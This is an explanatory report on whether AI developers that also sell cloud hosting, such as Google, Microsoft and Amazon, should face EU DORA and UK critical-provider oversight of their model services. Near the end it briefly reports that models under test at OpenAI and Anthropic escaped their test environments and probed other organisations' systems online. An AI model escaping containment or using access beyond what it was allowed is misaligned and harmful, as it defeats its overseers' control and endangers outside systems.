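# Should frontier AI developers that run cloud infrastructure face critical-provider oversight?

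## Companies that both train AI models and host other firms' computing

Banks, insurers and stock exchanges increasingly run their computing on machines owned by a few technology companies. Several of these companies also train frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability available. Google, for example, may run a bank's payment systems and train its Gemini models in the same data centres. Financial authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom can now supervise such suppliers directly, because an outage at one of them could halt many financial firms at once. This supervision, called critical-provider oversight, grew out of worries about cloud computing. Whether it should also cover the AI models these companies build and sell remains unsettled.

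An integrated provider is a company that trains frontier models and also sells cloud hosting to outside customers. A bank might keep its account records on the company's servers and use the company's model to screen payments for fraud, so a single fault in a data centre could make both unavailable. The company's own researchers also want the chips that its customers rent, so the company has an interest in how it allocates them.

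### From the data centre to the application

An AI service offered by a bank has four layers. The bottom layer is the data centre, a building with a power supply, cooling, network cables and racks of chips. AI work relies mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs. The second layer is the hosting service, which rents out computing, storage and networking so that customers can run their own systems. The third is the model service, in which the supplier runs an AI model and customers send it requests over a network and receive the output. The top layer is the application, the product that people use, such as the bank's chat assistant.

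Suppose someone asks that assistant about an unfamiliar card payment. The bank's application passes the question to a model service. The model's developer may run the service on servers rented from a hosting company, which may itself rent the building. A power failure in the building can stop everything that depends on it. A fault in the model service alone does less damage, because the assistant stops answering but payments that run on ordinary hosting continue. The harm a failed model can do therefore depends on what the bank has built on it.

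The brand on an AI product is a poor guide to who owns the infrastructure behind it. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*, from the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), notes that a technology giant "building AI capacity" may own the whole site, put its own machines in a landlord's empty building, or rent computing that another company owns and runs. Meta uses more than one of these arrangements at once. Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026) quotes a Bernstein analyst who put Meta's data-centre capacity at 20 gigawatts. In March 2026, Meta also agreed to take $12 billion of computing from Nebius, a specialist AI host.

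### Three ways for a bank to obtain a model

A bank can buy access to a model directly from its developer. The bank's software then sends requests to the developer's API, a fixed interface through which one program calls another. Meta began selling its Muse Spark 1.1 model this way in mid-2026, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Large buyers can also reserve capacity. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Guaranteed Capacity, with commitments of one, two or three years and larger discounts for longer terms, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *OpenAI*. OpenAI measures the capacity in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and customers spend their commitment on OpenAI's own products, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* explained. Guaranteed Capacity therefore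 reserves use of OpenAI's models, not servers on which a bank could run its own software, such as its payroll system.

Banks can also buy AI models through their existing cloud accounts, because cloud companies list models from several developers beside their databases and storage. For years, Microsoft's Azure was the main way for large firms to buy OpenAI's models at scale. Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier* reports that a firm running most of its systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud can now buy them there without rebuilding around Microsoft. Buying a model this way is convenient, but it also ties the model more closely to the cloud that runs the bank's other systems.

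The bank can also run a copy of a model itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Small open-weight models need very little hardware. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, ran one called Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. A bank would more likely run a larger model on rented servers, in which case it buys hosting but no model service. An outage at the developer cannot affect that copy, but the bank must run and update it and still depends on the host.

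On the direct route, a model service can falter even when all the data centres it runs on are working, because demand can exceed computing capacity. Techzine's *Anthropic leases data center capacity from CoreWeave* reported that demand for Anthropic's Claude models has at times forced the company to take products offline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told developers in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold; Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) connected the shortage to usage limits that had frustrated customers.

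### Which companies do both

The table sorts the main companies by their position in the second half of 2026.

| Company | Trains frontier models | Sells hosting to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Yes | Yes, to a few very large customers |
| Meta | Yes | Under consideration in July 2026 |
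| OpenAI | Yes | Explored in November 2025; mainly rents |
| Anthropic | Yes | No; mainly rents |
| Oracle | No | Yes |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon matter most for finance because of their size. TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business definitely on the table* gives Amazon about a third of the cloud market and the other two together another third, so companies that both train AI models and rent out computing already supply most of the world's rented computing. In China, Alibaba also does both, training the Qwen models and running Alibaba Cloud. Oracle rents servers to AI developers, including OpenAI, but has no frontier model of its own.

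SpaceX, the newest integrated provider, acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and with it the Colossus data centres in Tennessee. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic, a direct competitor, use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, as quoted by Willison, the agreements give Anthropic capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, so the owner and its customer share that data centre. Axios, by contrast, described Anthropic as using Colossus 1 while xAI worked at Colossus 2.

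Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and Google, though a cloud company itself, rents from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. The SpaceX division that includes these leases took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). At the full monthly rate, Anthropic alone would account for about half of that. These customers are AI developers, however. A bank would deal with SpaceX only indirectly, as the host of a model it buys from another company, and may not expect that either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice.

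Meta, which trains its own models, may also start hosting other firms' computing. Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder as the company's "first frontier model" when Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results. In July, he had listed "potentially selling compute directly" among Meta's opportunities with business customers, and added that outsiders were offering well above what Meta had paid for its computing. But eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* (2026) noted the same month that Meta had the infrastructure but no cloud service that enterprises could buy. Anthropic was a possible first customer, in a deal worth perhaps $10 billion over two years, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) cautioned that the talks were at an early stage and might collapse. Meanwhile, Meta's spending on other companies' clouds was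 rising.

OpenAI mainly rents computing capacity from other firms. According to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, it spreads its work across Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and CoreWeave, another specialist AI host, alongside its own Stargate data-centre project, and has committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure. In January 2026 it added up to 750 megawatts from the chipmaker Cerebras over three years, a deal that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity* (2026) valued at more than $10 billion. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was looking at ways to sell computing capacity more directly. Mitchell (2025), in *Is OpenAI planning an AI cloud to rival AWS, Azure & Google?*, took this as the first public sign that OpenAI might become a cloud provider. It launched Guaranteed Capacity six months later, but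 that did not make it a cloud provider.

Anthropic rents computing from an even wider range of suppliers, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even some of the sites built especially for Anthropic will have other owners. Macquarie (2026) announced that funds run by Macquarie Asset Management will own a new data-centre platform jointly with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, with Anthropic as the main tenant. Anthropic must pay for computing for years while its customers can leave at any time, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, identified as a threat to its margins if demand slows. The danger does not look immediate, since Mowshowitz also counts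 $131 billion in hand. Still, a bank that relies on a model has reason to ask about the developer's finances as well as its servers.

### Concentration, resilience and substitutability

Much of the argument over these companies relies on a few terms from financial supervision. One is concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail together because they depend on the same few suppliers. If every bakery in a town buys its flour from one mill, a fire at the mill leaves them all without bread, however well each is run. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) describes the same risk in finance. When many firms rely on one outside company for key services, its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it.

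It can be hard for customers of AI developers to tell when those developers share a supplier. CoreWeave rents computing to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Techzine. A bank that buys models from two of them to spread its risk might find that both run in the same data centers. How serious this is depends on how much of each developer's computing CoreWeave handles and whether the developer can move it elsewhere quickly.

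Operational resilience is the ability to keep important services running, or restore them in time, when something breaks. For example, a hospital with a backup generator can continue surgery during a power cut.

Substitutability means how quickly and fully a customer can replace a supplier's service. A commuter whose railway line closes can take a bus the same morning, but the bus may be slower and may not have room for all the displaced passengers. Similarly, banks that all try to leave a failed supplier on the same day could find that the alternatives perform worse and lack the capacity to serve them all.

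### Why finance acted first

Each bank can examine its own suppliers, but it cannot easily see how many competitors rely on the same ones. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. According to HM Treasury, the committee has monitored financial firms' reliance on outside suppliers since 2017 and on cloud companies in particular since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a small number of cloud and other critical providers could increase the risks to financial stability unless authorities gained more direct oversight of those providers' resilience. The government announced plans for such oversight in 2022, and Parliament granted the legal powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The EU took a similar approach with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

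The first UK designations, which formally bring named suppliers under this oversight, took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Treasury had found more than 65% of UK organisations rely on those four for their infrastructure. That figure supports the worry about hosting, but it doesn't measure how much banks depend on AI models.

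The committee reached its 2021 conclusion more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was concerned that services many firms need might stop, and that nobody could check beforehand how well the supplier had prepared. That reasoning did not depend on AI or on anything specific to rented servers, so it would apply equally to a model that hundreds of banks called every minute and could not quickly replace.

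Different readings of that history lead to three answers. Financial authorities could designate model services as critical and supervise the AI models that finance comes to depend on, as they now supervise hosting. They could instead keep the present cloud oversight, on the view that it already covers the computers many of the models run on and that banks should be responsible for the tools they choose. Or legislators could write a separate law for frontier AI, because a powerful model may endanger people who have no connection with a bank.

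## How a technology supplier is placed under financial oversight

In the EU, three agencies review data on financial firms' technology contracts and publish a list of critical suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers by regulation, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. As of early December 2026, both lists included cloud units of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but neither included a company whose main business is AI models.

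### The EU: registers, thresholds and a list

The three EU agencies are known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). The European Banking Authority covers banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers investment firms and markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority covers insurers and pension funds. Their evidence comes mainly from financial firms, which DORA requires to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services. National supervisors ask firms for these registers and report them to the ESAs, as the ESAs' *Corrigendum to Decision of the European Banking Authority* (2025) specifies. The ESAs can use the combined registers to count how many firms have signed with the same supplier.

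Much depends on whether a service supports a "critical or important function", which DORA defines as one whose disruption would materially harm a firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. Payment processing would qualify at almost any bank, but drafting marketing emails probably would not.

Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria for calling a supplier critical: the damage its failure would do, the importance of the firms that use it, their reliance on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step assessment. The ESAs first rule out suppliers that miss any numerical threshold, then use their judgement to assess the rest.

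| Criterion | Step 1: numerical threshold | Step 2: what the ESAs judge |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a failure | The supplier supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in one category (such as banks or insurers), and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets | How badly a stoppage would hit those firms, and how far the supplier depends on the same subcontractors |
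| Importance of the users | Users include one bank of global importance, three other systemically important banks, or one such bank with an importance score above 3,000; and also one systemic market operator, such as a clearing house, or three other systemic non-banks | How far the users depend on one another |
| Reliance for critical or important functions | No separate threshold | Whether the service is critical to the firms' activities |
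| Substitutability | For 10% or more of the firms in one category, no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same service, or moving to one would be highly difficult | Whether real alternatives exist |

Suppose the EU had 1,000 insurers. A supplier that supported critical functions at 100 large insurers that together held half the sector's assets would meet the first threshold, but one that did so at 300 small insurers with 5% of the assets would miss it. A developer might still fail on substitutability, however many banks it served, if they could swap its model for a rival's within days. The reference to capacity could instead make an AI developer count as hard to replace, since a rival model is no alternative if its developer lacks the chips to serve the new customers.

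The ESAs may use other information in addition to the registers. They run the assessment yearly, so a model that banks adopt quickly could be in wide use for months before it affects the list.

A supplier can object before its designation becomes final. Under the procedure published on EUR-Lex, it has six weeks from notification of the assessment to send a reasoned statement, and the authorities may then ask for more information. If they designate the supplier, oversight must begin within a month of the final notice, and the supplier must tell its financial customers that it has become a critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP).

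One of the three ESAs then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. The choice depends on the assets of the supplier's users. If the banks that use a cloud company hold more assets than the insurers and the investment firms that use it, the European Banking Authority takes the lead. The lead overseer can request information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations.

DORA exempts some suppliers, including financial firms that provide ICT services to other financial firms, and companies that work in a single member state for firms active only there. Neither exemption would cover a large AI developer with customers across Europe. A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, and the ESAs must decide within six months. The standard for these applicants is less clear. Article 31 refers them to the ordinary designation power, which is based on the four criteria, while a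 recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) presents the voluntary route as an option for suppliers that were not designated under those criteria.

The ESAs published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Amazon Web Services is on it, and PwC Legal gives the legal names of many of the others. These include the cloud companies Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Nederland B.V.; the data centre operators Equinix (EMEA) B.V. and InterXion HeadQuarters B.V.; and the telecoms operators Deutsche Telekom AG and Orange SA. The list also includes business software and IT services companies, such as SAP SE, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services Limited, and financial technology and data specialists, such as Fidelity National Information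 Services, Inc. and LSEG Data and Risk Limited.

DORA requires the ESAs to update the list every year, but no second list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. On 3 December, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still referred to the 19 suppliers listed in November 2025 and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them. At a conference in Paris the day before, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work under DORA, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework.

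### The UK: a judgement by the Treasury

UK law sets no numerical thresholds for designating a supplier. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it considers that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Treasury explains in its 2024 guidance that it must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them. A company with few customers could therefore qualify if one of them ran a major payment system.

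The process normally starts with a recommendation from the regulators: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Treasury can also act without one. If it thinks the case has merit, it writes to the supplier and usually gives it three months to make formal representations. It must also consult the regulators. The Treasury generally decides within another three months.

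Ministers then designate the supplier as a critical third party (CTP) through regulations, which Parliament neither debates nor approves. The regulators review the list of CTPs regularly and can recommend removing a company.

The UK authorities have more discretion than the ESAs and publish less about the threshold for designation. A developer could estimate from its own sales whether it was close to the EU's 10% thresholds, at least for direct customers, but it has no equivalent figure to check in the UK. The Treasury can also respond to a new kind of dependence without first rewriting a formula. The regulators should also have better evidence from 18 March 2027, when new rules will require firms to report on their third-party arrangements. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* says this reporting should help the regulators identify candidates for designation.

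The regulators set out their rules for designated suppliers in two policy statements, the PRA's 16/24 and the FCA's 24/16, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after its designation, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* points out. At their centre are six fundamental rules, similar to those that banks themselves must follow. A designated supplier must:

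1. act with integrity;
2. act with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them what they would reasonably expect to know.

More detailed requirements cover subjects such as governance, supply chains and cyber security, along with testing and incident reporting.

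The Treasury has designated suppliers in two rounds. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named four cloud companies in July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five additions in November.

| Legal entity | Main business with financial firms | Round |
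|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud | In force from 13 July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud | In force from 13 July 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud | In force from 13 July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud | In force from 13 July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management software | Announced 17 November 2026 |
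| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and trading tools | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Securities processing | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | Announced 17 November 2026 |

The second round matters for the AI question because it extended the regime beyond cloud hosting. BlackRock, for example, supplies financial institutions with Aladdin, a software platform for managing investments. Adding a model service on which many firms depended would be no more unusual. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers. By the end of November, the Treasury had designated the cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. The law does not limit the number of designations,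 though the government expects the total to remain small.

### The designated company and its services

Designation applies to a legal entity, and a large technology group contains many. Google Cloud EMEA Limited sells Google's cloud services in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a different part of the group and is on neither list. The Treasury told the Treasury Committee, in a letter that HSF Kramer quotes, that its assessments had included "identifying the most relevant entity for designation".

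The EU and the UK sometimes chose different companies in the same group. For Oracle, the ESAs named a Dutch company and the Treasury named a British one. Both named the same Google company and the same Microsoft company. Other entries on the EU list, such as SAP SE and Deutsche Telekom AG, are parent companies.

The EU list often names a subsidiary, but Article 31 requires the ESAs to apply the criteria to the ICT services of the supplier's whole group. This rule affects integrated providers and specialist developers differently. Google can meet the thresholds through its hosting business even if no bank depends on Gemini, whereas Anthropic would have to qualify on its model services alone.

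DORA is less clear about how far oversight extends within a group after designation. The group must choose one legal entity as a point of contact for the lead overseer, but Article 31 does not specify the duties of sister companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

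DORA exempts "intra-group" ICT providers. One of its recitals describes them broadly, as suppliers that mainly serve their own group, but the binding definition on EUR-Lex covers only members of a financial group. Under that definition, an AI laboratory that belongs to a technology group and supplies only that group is not exempt, and the ESAs could in principle assess it as a subcontractor of the group's cloud unit. They have not said publicly that they intend to.

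The UK regime's second limit is that oversight applies only to a designated company's systemic services, which are those whose disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. HM Treasury states that oversight does not extend to the company's wider operations. Hosting bank payment systems could count as a systemic service, but training the company's next AI model ordinarily would not, even if it took place in the same building.

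When HM Treasury designates a company, it sends a letter identifying the services it considers material at that point. It publishes the designation regulations and a list of designated companies, but does not commit in its guidance to publishing the letters. Outsiders can therefore see that Google Cloud EMEA Limited is a CTP, but not whether the regulators oversee its model services.

The regulators periodically review the set of material services and may change it. They could apparently add a model service at Google, Microsoft or Amazon without new regulations, because those companies are already designated. The Treasury would have to go through the full designation process to bring OpenAI or Anthropic directly under oversight. Oversight of AI models could therefore begin much sooner at the integrated providers than at the specialist developers that compete with them.

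The EU has no equivalent list of services for each supplier. ESMA describes the lead overseer's task as assessing whether the supplier manages risk well enough to keep its services to financial firms resilient. This is broader than the UK approach because it covers services to financial firms in general, but it does not make the overseer generally responsible for the safety of an AI model or its effects outside finance.

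### The American alternative

The United States has no comparable designation regime. Its federal banking agencies rely instead on the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to perform services covered by the Act, the bank's regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the start of the service, whichever comes first. The agencies coordinate their examinations of the largest suppliers and can share the findings with the banks those suppliers serve.

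This approach has an advantage over the European regimes: American examiners don't need to show that a supplier is critical to the whole system, so they could look at a model service as soon as a single bank began to use it for covered work. Which uses are covered may be disputed. The Act refers to clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions, a description written decades before cloud computing. Fraud scoring fits it fairly easily, but a general-purpose assistant for bank staff is a harder case.

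The Act also lacks several features of the EU and UK regimes. It sets no public test for deciding which suppliers matter to the financial system, and the agencies do not publish a list of the companies they examine. It applies only when a company serves a bank, so it gives no general power over companies that serve only insurers, investment funds or stock exchanges. It also contains no set of resilience duties written for critical suppliers. Examiners can find weaknesses in the work a supplier does for banks, but the Act gives nobody a mandate to oversee the supplier on behalf of the financial system as a whole.

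### One model bought in two ways

Suppose a bank with branches in Frankfurt and London uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud. It first buys the model directly from a specialist developer, then a year later switches to the same model in its cloud company's catalogue. The switch changes the bank's position under the two regimes, even if its staff notice no difference.

In the direct purchase, the bank contracts with the developer. DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that users receive through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The definition does not mention AI models, but a model that the bank calls every minute over a network fits it well. The contract therefore belongs in the bank's register, with the developer as supplier. If the developer rents servers from a cloud company, that company is its subcontractor. Because fraud screening probably supports a critical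 or important function, the bank must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

If the developer is OpenAI or Anthropic, neither the EU nor the UK currently oversees it, but they may still oversee the company that hosts its model. Amazon Web Services, for instance, is on both the EU and UK oversight lists, though it is uncertain how closely overseers would examine hosting sold to an AI developer rather than to a bank. If the developer uses SpaceX's Colossus data centres, neither the developer nor SpaceX is on either list. In every case, the bank remains responsible for managing the risk.

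When the bank moves to the catalogue, its contract is with the cloud company, perhaps Google Cloud EMEA Limited. It may not even need a new contract, since the model can be one more service under an existing one. The register now shows a designated supplier. What has become of the developer depends on how the cloud company provides the model:

- If the developer still runs the model and the cloud company passes on the bank's requests, the developer is providing part of the service and looks like a subcontractor.
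- If the cloud company runs its own copy under licence, the developer has supplied software and may have no part in the daily service. Its status is then doubtful.
- If the bank must also accept the developer's own terms, it may have a second contract and need a second entry in the register.

DORA's definitions do not settle whether a developer that only licenses its model to a cloud company is a subcontractor. DORA has no general definition of a subcontractor, but it defines one "established in a third country" as a company outside the EU that has a contract with an ICT provider. Read literally, this definition would include an American developer with such a license. But the ordinary meaning of subcontracting suggests that the developer must perform some of the work.

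The EU and UK regimes may differ in what they cover. The ESAs designate suppliers rather than particular services, so a designated cloud company's model service appears to fall within EU oversight. The overseer could ask the cloud company how it keeps the model available and what it would do if the developer withdrew it, but would have a less direct view of the developer. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* suggests that the authorities might oversee such "fourth-party" suppliers more closely by assessing how designated companies manage their subcontracting. In the UK, coverage depends on whether the model is one of the cloud company's systemic services, which HM Treasury did not list when it announced the designations.

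Whether banks get a model directly or through a cloud catalogue can also affect whether its developer qualifies for designation. If the EU had 1,000 banks, 120 of them might use the same developer's model for critical functions, 60 directly and 60 through cloud catalogues. The developer would reach 6% of banks if only direct contracts counted, which is below the 10% threshold, and 12% if both groups counted. Article 31 supports the higher figure because it requires the ESAs to consider indirect reliance through subcontracting, and the European Commission confirms that they can assess and designate subcontractors. But if the cloud companies run the model under licence and the developer is not a subcontractor, the 60 banks using cloud catalogues might count only towards the cloud companies' totals. The developer could then stay below the threshold even though one faulty version of its model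 could disrupt fraud screening at all 120 banks.

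## The case for designating AI model services

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has made the firmest demand for oversight of AI suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster, its January 2026 report called on HM Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, to improve oversight and resilience.

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry in February 2025, wrote to AI providers in September and received their answers in October, according to the timeline in its *AI in financial services* (2025). That same month a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms, and the committee's chair began corresponding with the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister who handles financial services. The outage showed that a failure at one supplier can hit many firms at once. But the failure was in cloud hosting, so it supports designating AI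 developers only by analogy.

The committee published the Treasury's cautious reply in April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed the risks of AI need effective management, but pointed out that existing rules already oblige financial firms to manage them. The Treasury was gathering evidence to decide on possible designations. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

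The Treasury may since have done what the committee asked, depending on what "AI providers" means. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train frontier models, so a minister could say that the July designations covered three major AI providers. But the Treasury designated their cloud units, and oversight may not extend to the models those units sell. The Treasury usually gives a supplier three months to respond, so it seems too late to designate OpenAI or Anthropic by the year-end deadline unless it has already approached them privately.

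### The Mills Review

The Financial Conduct Authority commissioned its own review, published on 6 July 2026, four days before the Treasury made its first designations. Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, led the review, which examined how AI could change retail financial services by the end of the decade. PYMNTS's *UK Watchdog Urged to Consider Broader Oversight of AI Financial Firms* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a concern similar to the committee's, that financial firms depend on fairly few model developers and cloud companies, so trouble at one could spread widely. It also describes a concern that market power could shift from regulated firms to their technology suppliers.

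Mills suggested strengthening the FCA's authority over critical third parties. He also asked the FCA to consider whether large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should fall within its remit if they play a larger part in consumer finance. This second recommendation goes beyond resilience, because someone who asks a chatbot where to invest a pension may get bad guidance even when every server is working and no bank is involved. Designating the chatbot's developer as a critical third party would not help that person, because the regime covers services to financial firms.

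### The Paris remarks

At the Paris conference on DORA on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist developers were likely to qualify for designation. Business Quarter attributes that view to officials in general. The only remark it attributes to Marc Andries, the joint oversight director, is that AI companies were interested in joining. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) makes the weaker forecast that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

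Neither account describes a decision, and the ESAs announced no designation in Paris. The forecast still deserves some weight because the ESAs can see patterns in the contract registers that outsiders cannot. The companies' interest also matters, since a developer might apply for designation to reassure cautious banks, but expressing interest does not commit it to anything.

Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, told the conference that outside suppliers were directly or indirectly involved in 60% of the serious incidents reported to French supervisors, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026). That figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI developers in particular. Beau also doubted that the EU authorities' present powers could make the largest technology companies change, and that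 doubt applies to any new designation too.

### The argument in four steps

The case that these politicians and officials have made can be set out as follows:

1. Financial firms increasingly rely on AI models from a few suppliers.
2. No single firm can see or manage a dependence that it shares with many others.
3. Oversight of cloud hosting may leave the model services unexamined.
4. Existing law lets the authorities fill that gap without a new statute.

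**Growing reliance.** Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). However, that figure includes both banks that only draft marketing emails with a model and banks that screen every payment with one. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that most current uses involve limited autonomy, although AI agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Even a model with little autonomy can be important, since a bank may be unable to process its payments safely without a fraud filter that only flags payments for staff to check.

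Banks may also find it hard to avoid frontier models. Beau (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example in *Cybersécurité*, a September speech. Such models are becoming indispensable for cyber defence because they can find software weaknesses and write fixes. But to get the full benefit, a bank must often give the model very wide access to its systems, which creates a risk of compromise and may transfer valuable information to a few suppliers outside Europe.

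The evidence therefore shows that AI use is spreading and that some uses could become essential, but not that any particular developer already meets the legal tests, which depend on how much damage a failure would do. The EU registers are a better guide to that damage than surveys of AI use, because they identify the contracts that support critical or important functions.

Beau gave three reasons why reliance on a few suppliers makes financial firms vulnerable. An outage can stop many customers at once, as when AWS failed for fourteen hours in 2025. Firms that outsource work can lose the skill to judge its quality. Once a firm is locked in, its supplier can raise prices or make it pay for features it does not need.

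Beau's other example of a mass failure is closer to the AI case. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled 8.5 million computers around the world. A model developer could cause a similar failure by replacing a model with a flawed version, even if all its data centres were working. According to ECB research covered in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a common technology can link firms' risks even if each firm uses it for a different purpose.

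If 100 banks screen payments with one developer's model, each will probably spend only as much on a backup as its own losses would justify. Those losses leave out the harm to everyone else if all 100 banks stop at once. The strongest argument for designation is that a public authority can consider the combined loss.

There are two objections to designating AI model services. The first is that financial firms can audit suppliers jointly. Beau praised the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, through which several large German financial firms audit the main cloud providers together. Firms could try the same with model developers, although a joint audit would not reveal how many firms outside the group depended on the same model. The second is that the authorities can use contract registers to map a shared dependence without designating anyone. Designation is useful after that mapping, when someone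 has to question the supplier about its weaknesses and press it to correct them on behalf of all its financial customers.

Designation would also not address every risk that comes from sharing a model. If similar models led many investment firms to sell the same bonds on the same morning, the market could fall sharply even though each model was working as intended. The UK test refers to the failure or disruption of a supplier's services, which describes an outage or a faulty update much better than this kind of herding.

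In the UK, oversight of a designated company covers only its systemic services, so it could miss the company's AI models. Regulators might examine the servers that Google rents to banks without ever examining Gemini.

The gap looks narrower in the EU. On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) published a joint statement on the technology risks of frontier AI (EIOPA, 2026). Pinsent Masons reports that the ESAs had already begun "targeted engagement" with some designated suppliers, including a review of how those suppliers assess and mitigate frontier AI risks. The ESAs' oversight will increasingly address these risks, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). EU overseers can evidently ask a designated cloud company about AI without designating it again.

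However, those questions appear to be mainly about cyber attacks. The Law Society of Ireland's *Warning for finance firms on ‘frontier’ AI* recounts that the statement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that models under test had escaped their test environments and probed other organisations' systems over the internet. A cloud company could be well defended against such a model and still have no good plan for a failure of the model service it sells to banks. The ESAs' engagement with designated suppliers also does not extend to OpenAI or Anthropic.

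The authorities seem to have the legal power to designate AI model services. Morrison Foerster notes that the UK regime can apply to any supplier, whether or not it sells technology. DORA's definition of ICT services fits a model that a bank calls over a network. The ESAs described DORA and the EU's AI Act as a "solid foundation" for tackling the risks of highly capable models.

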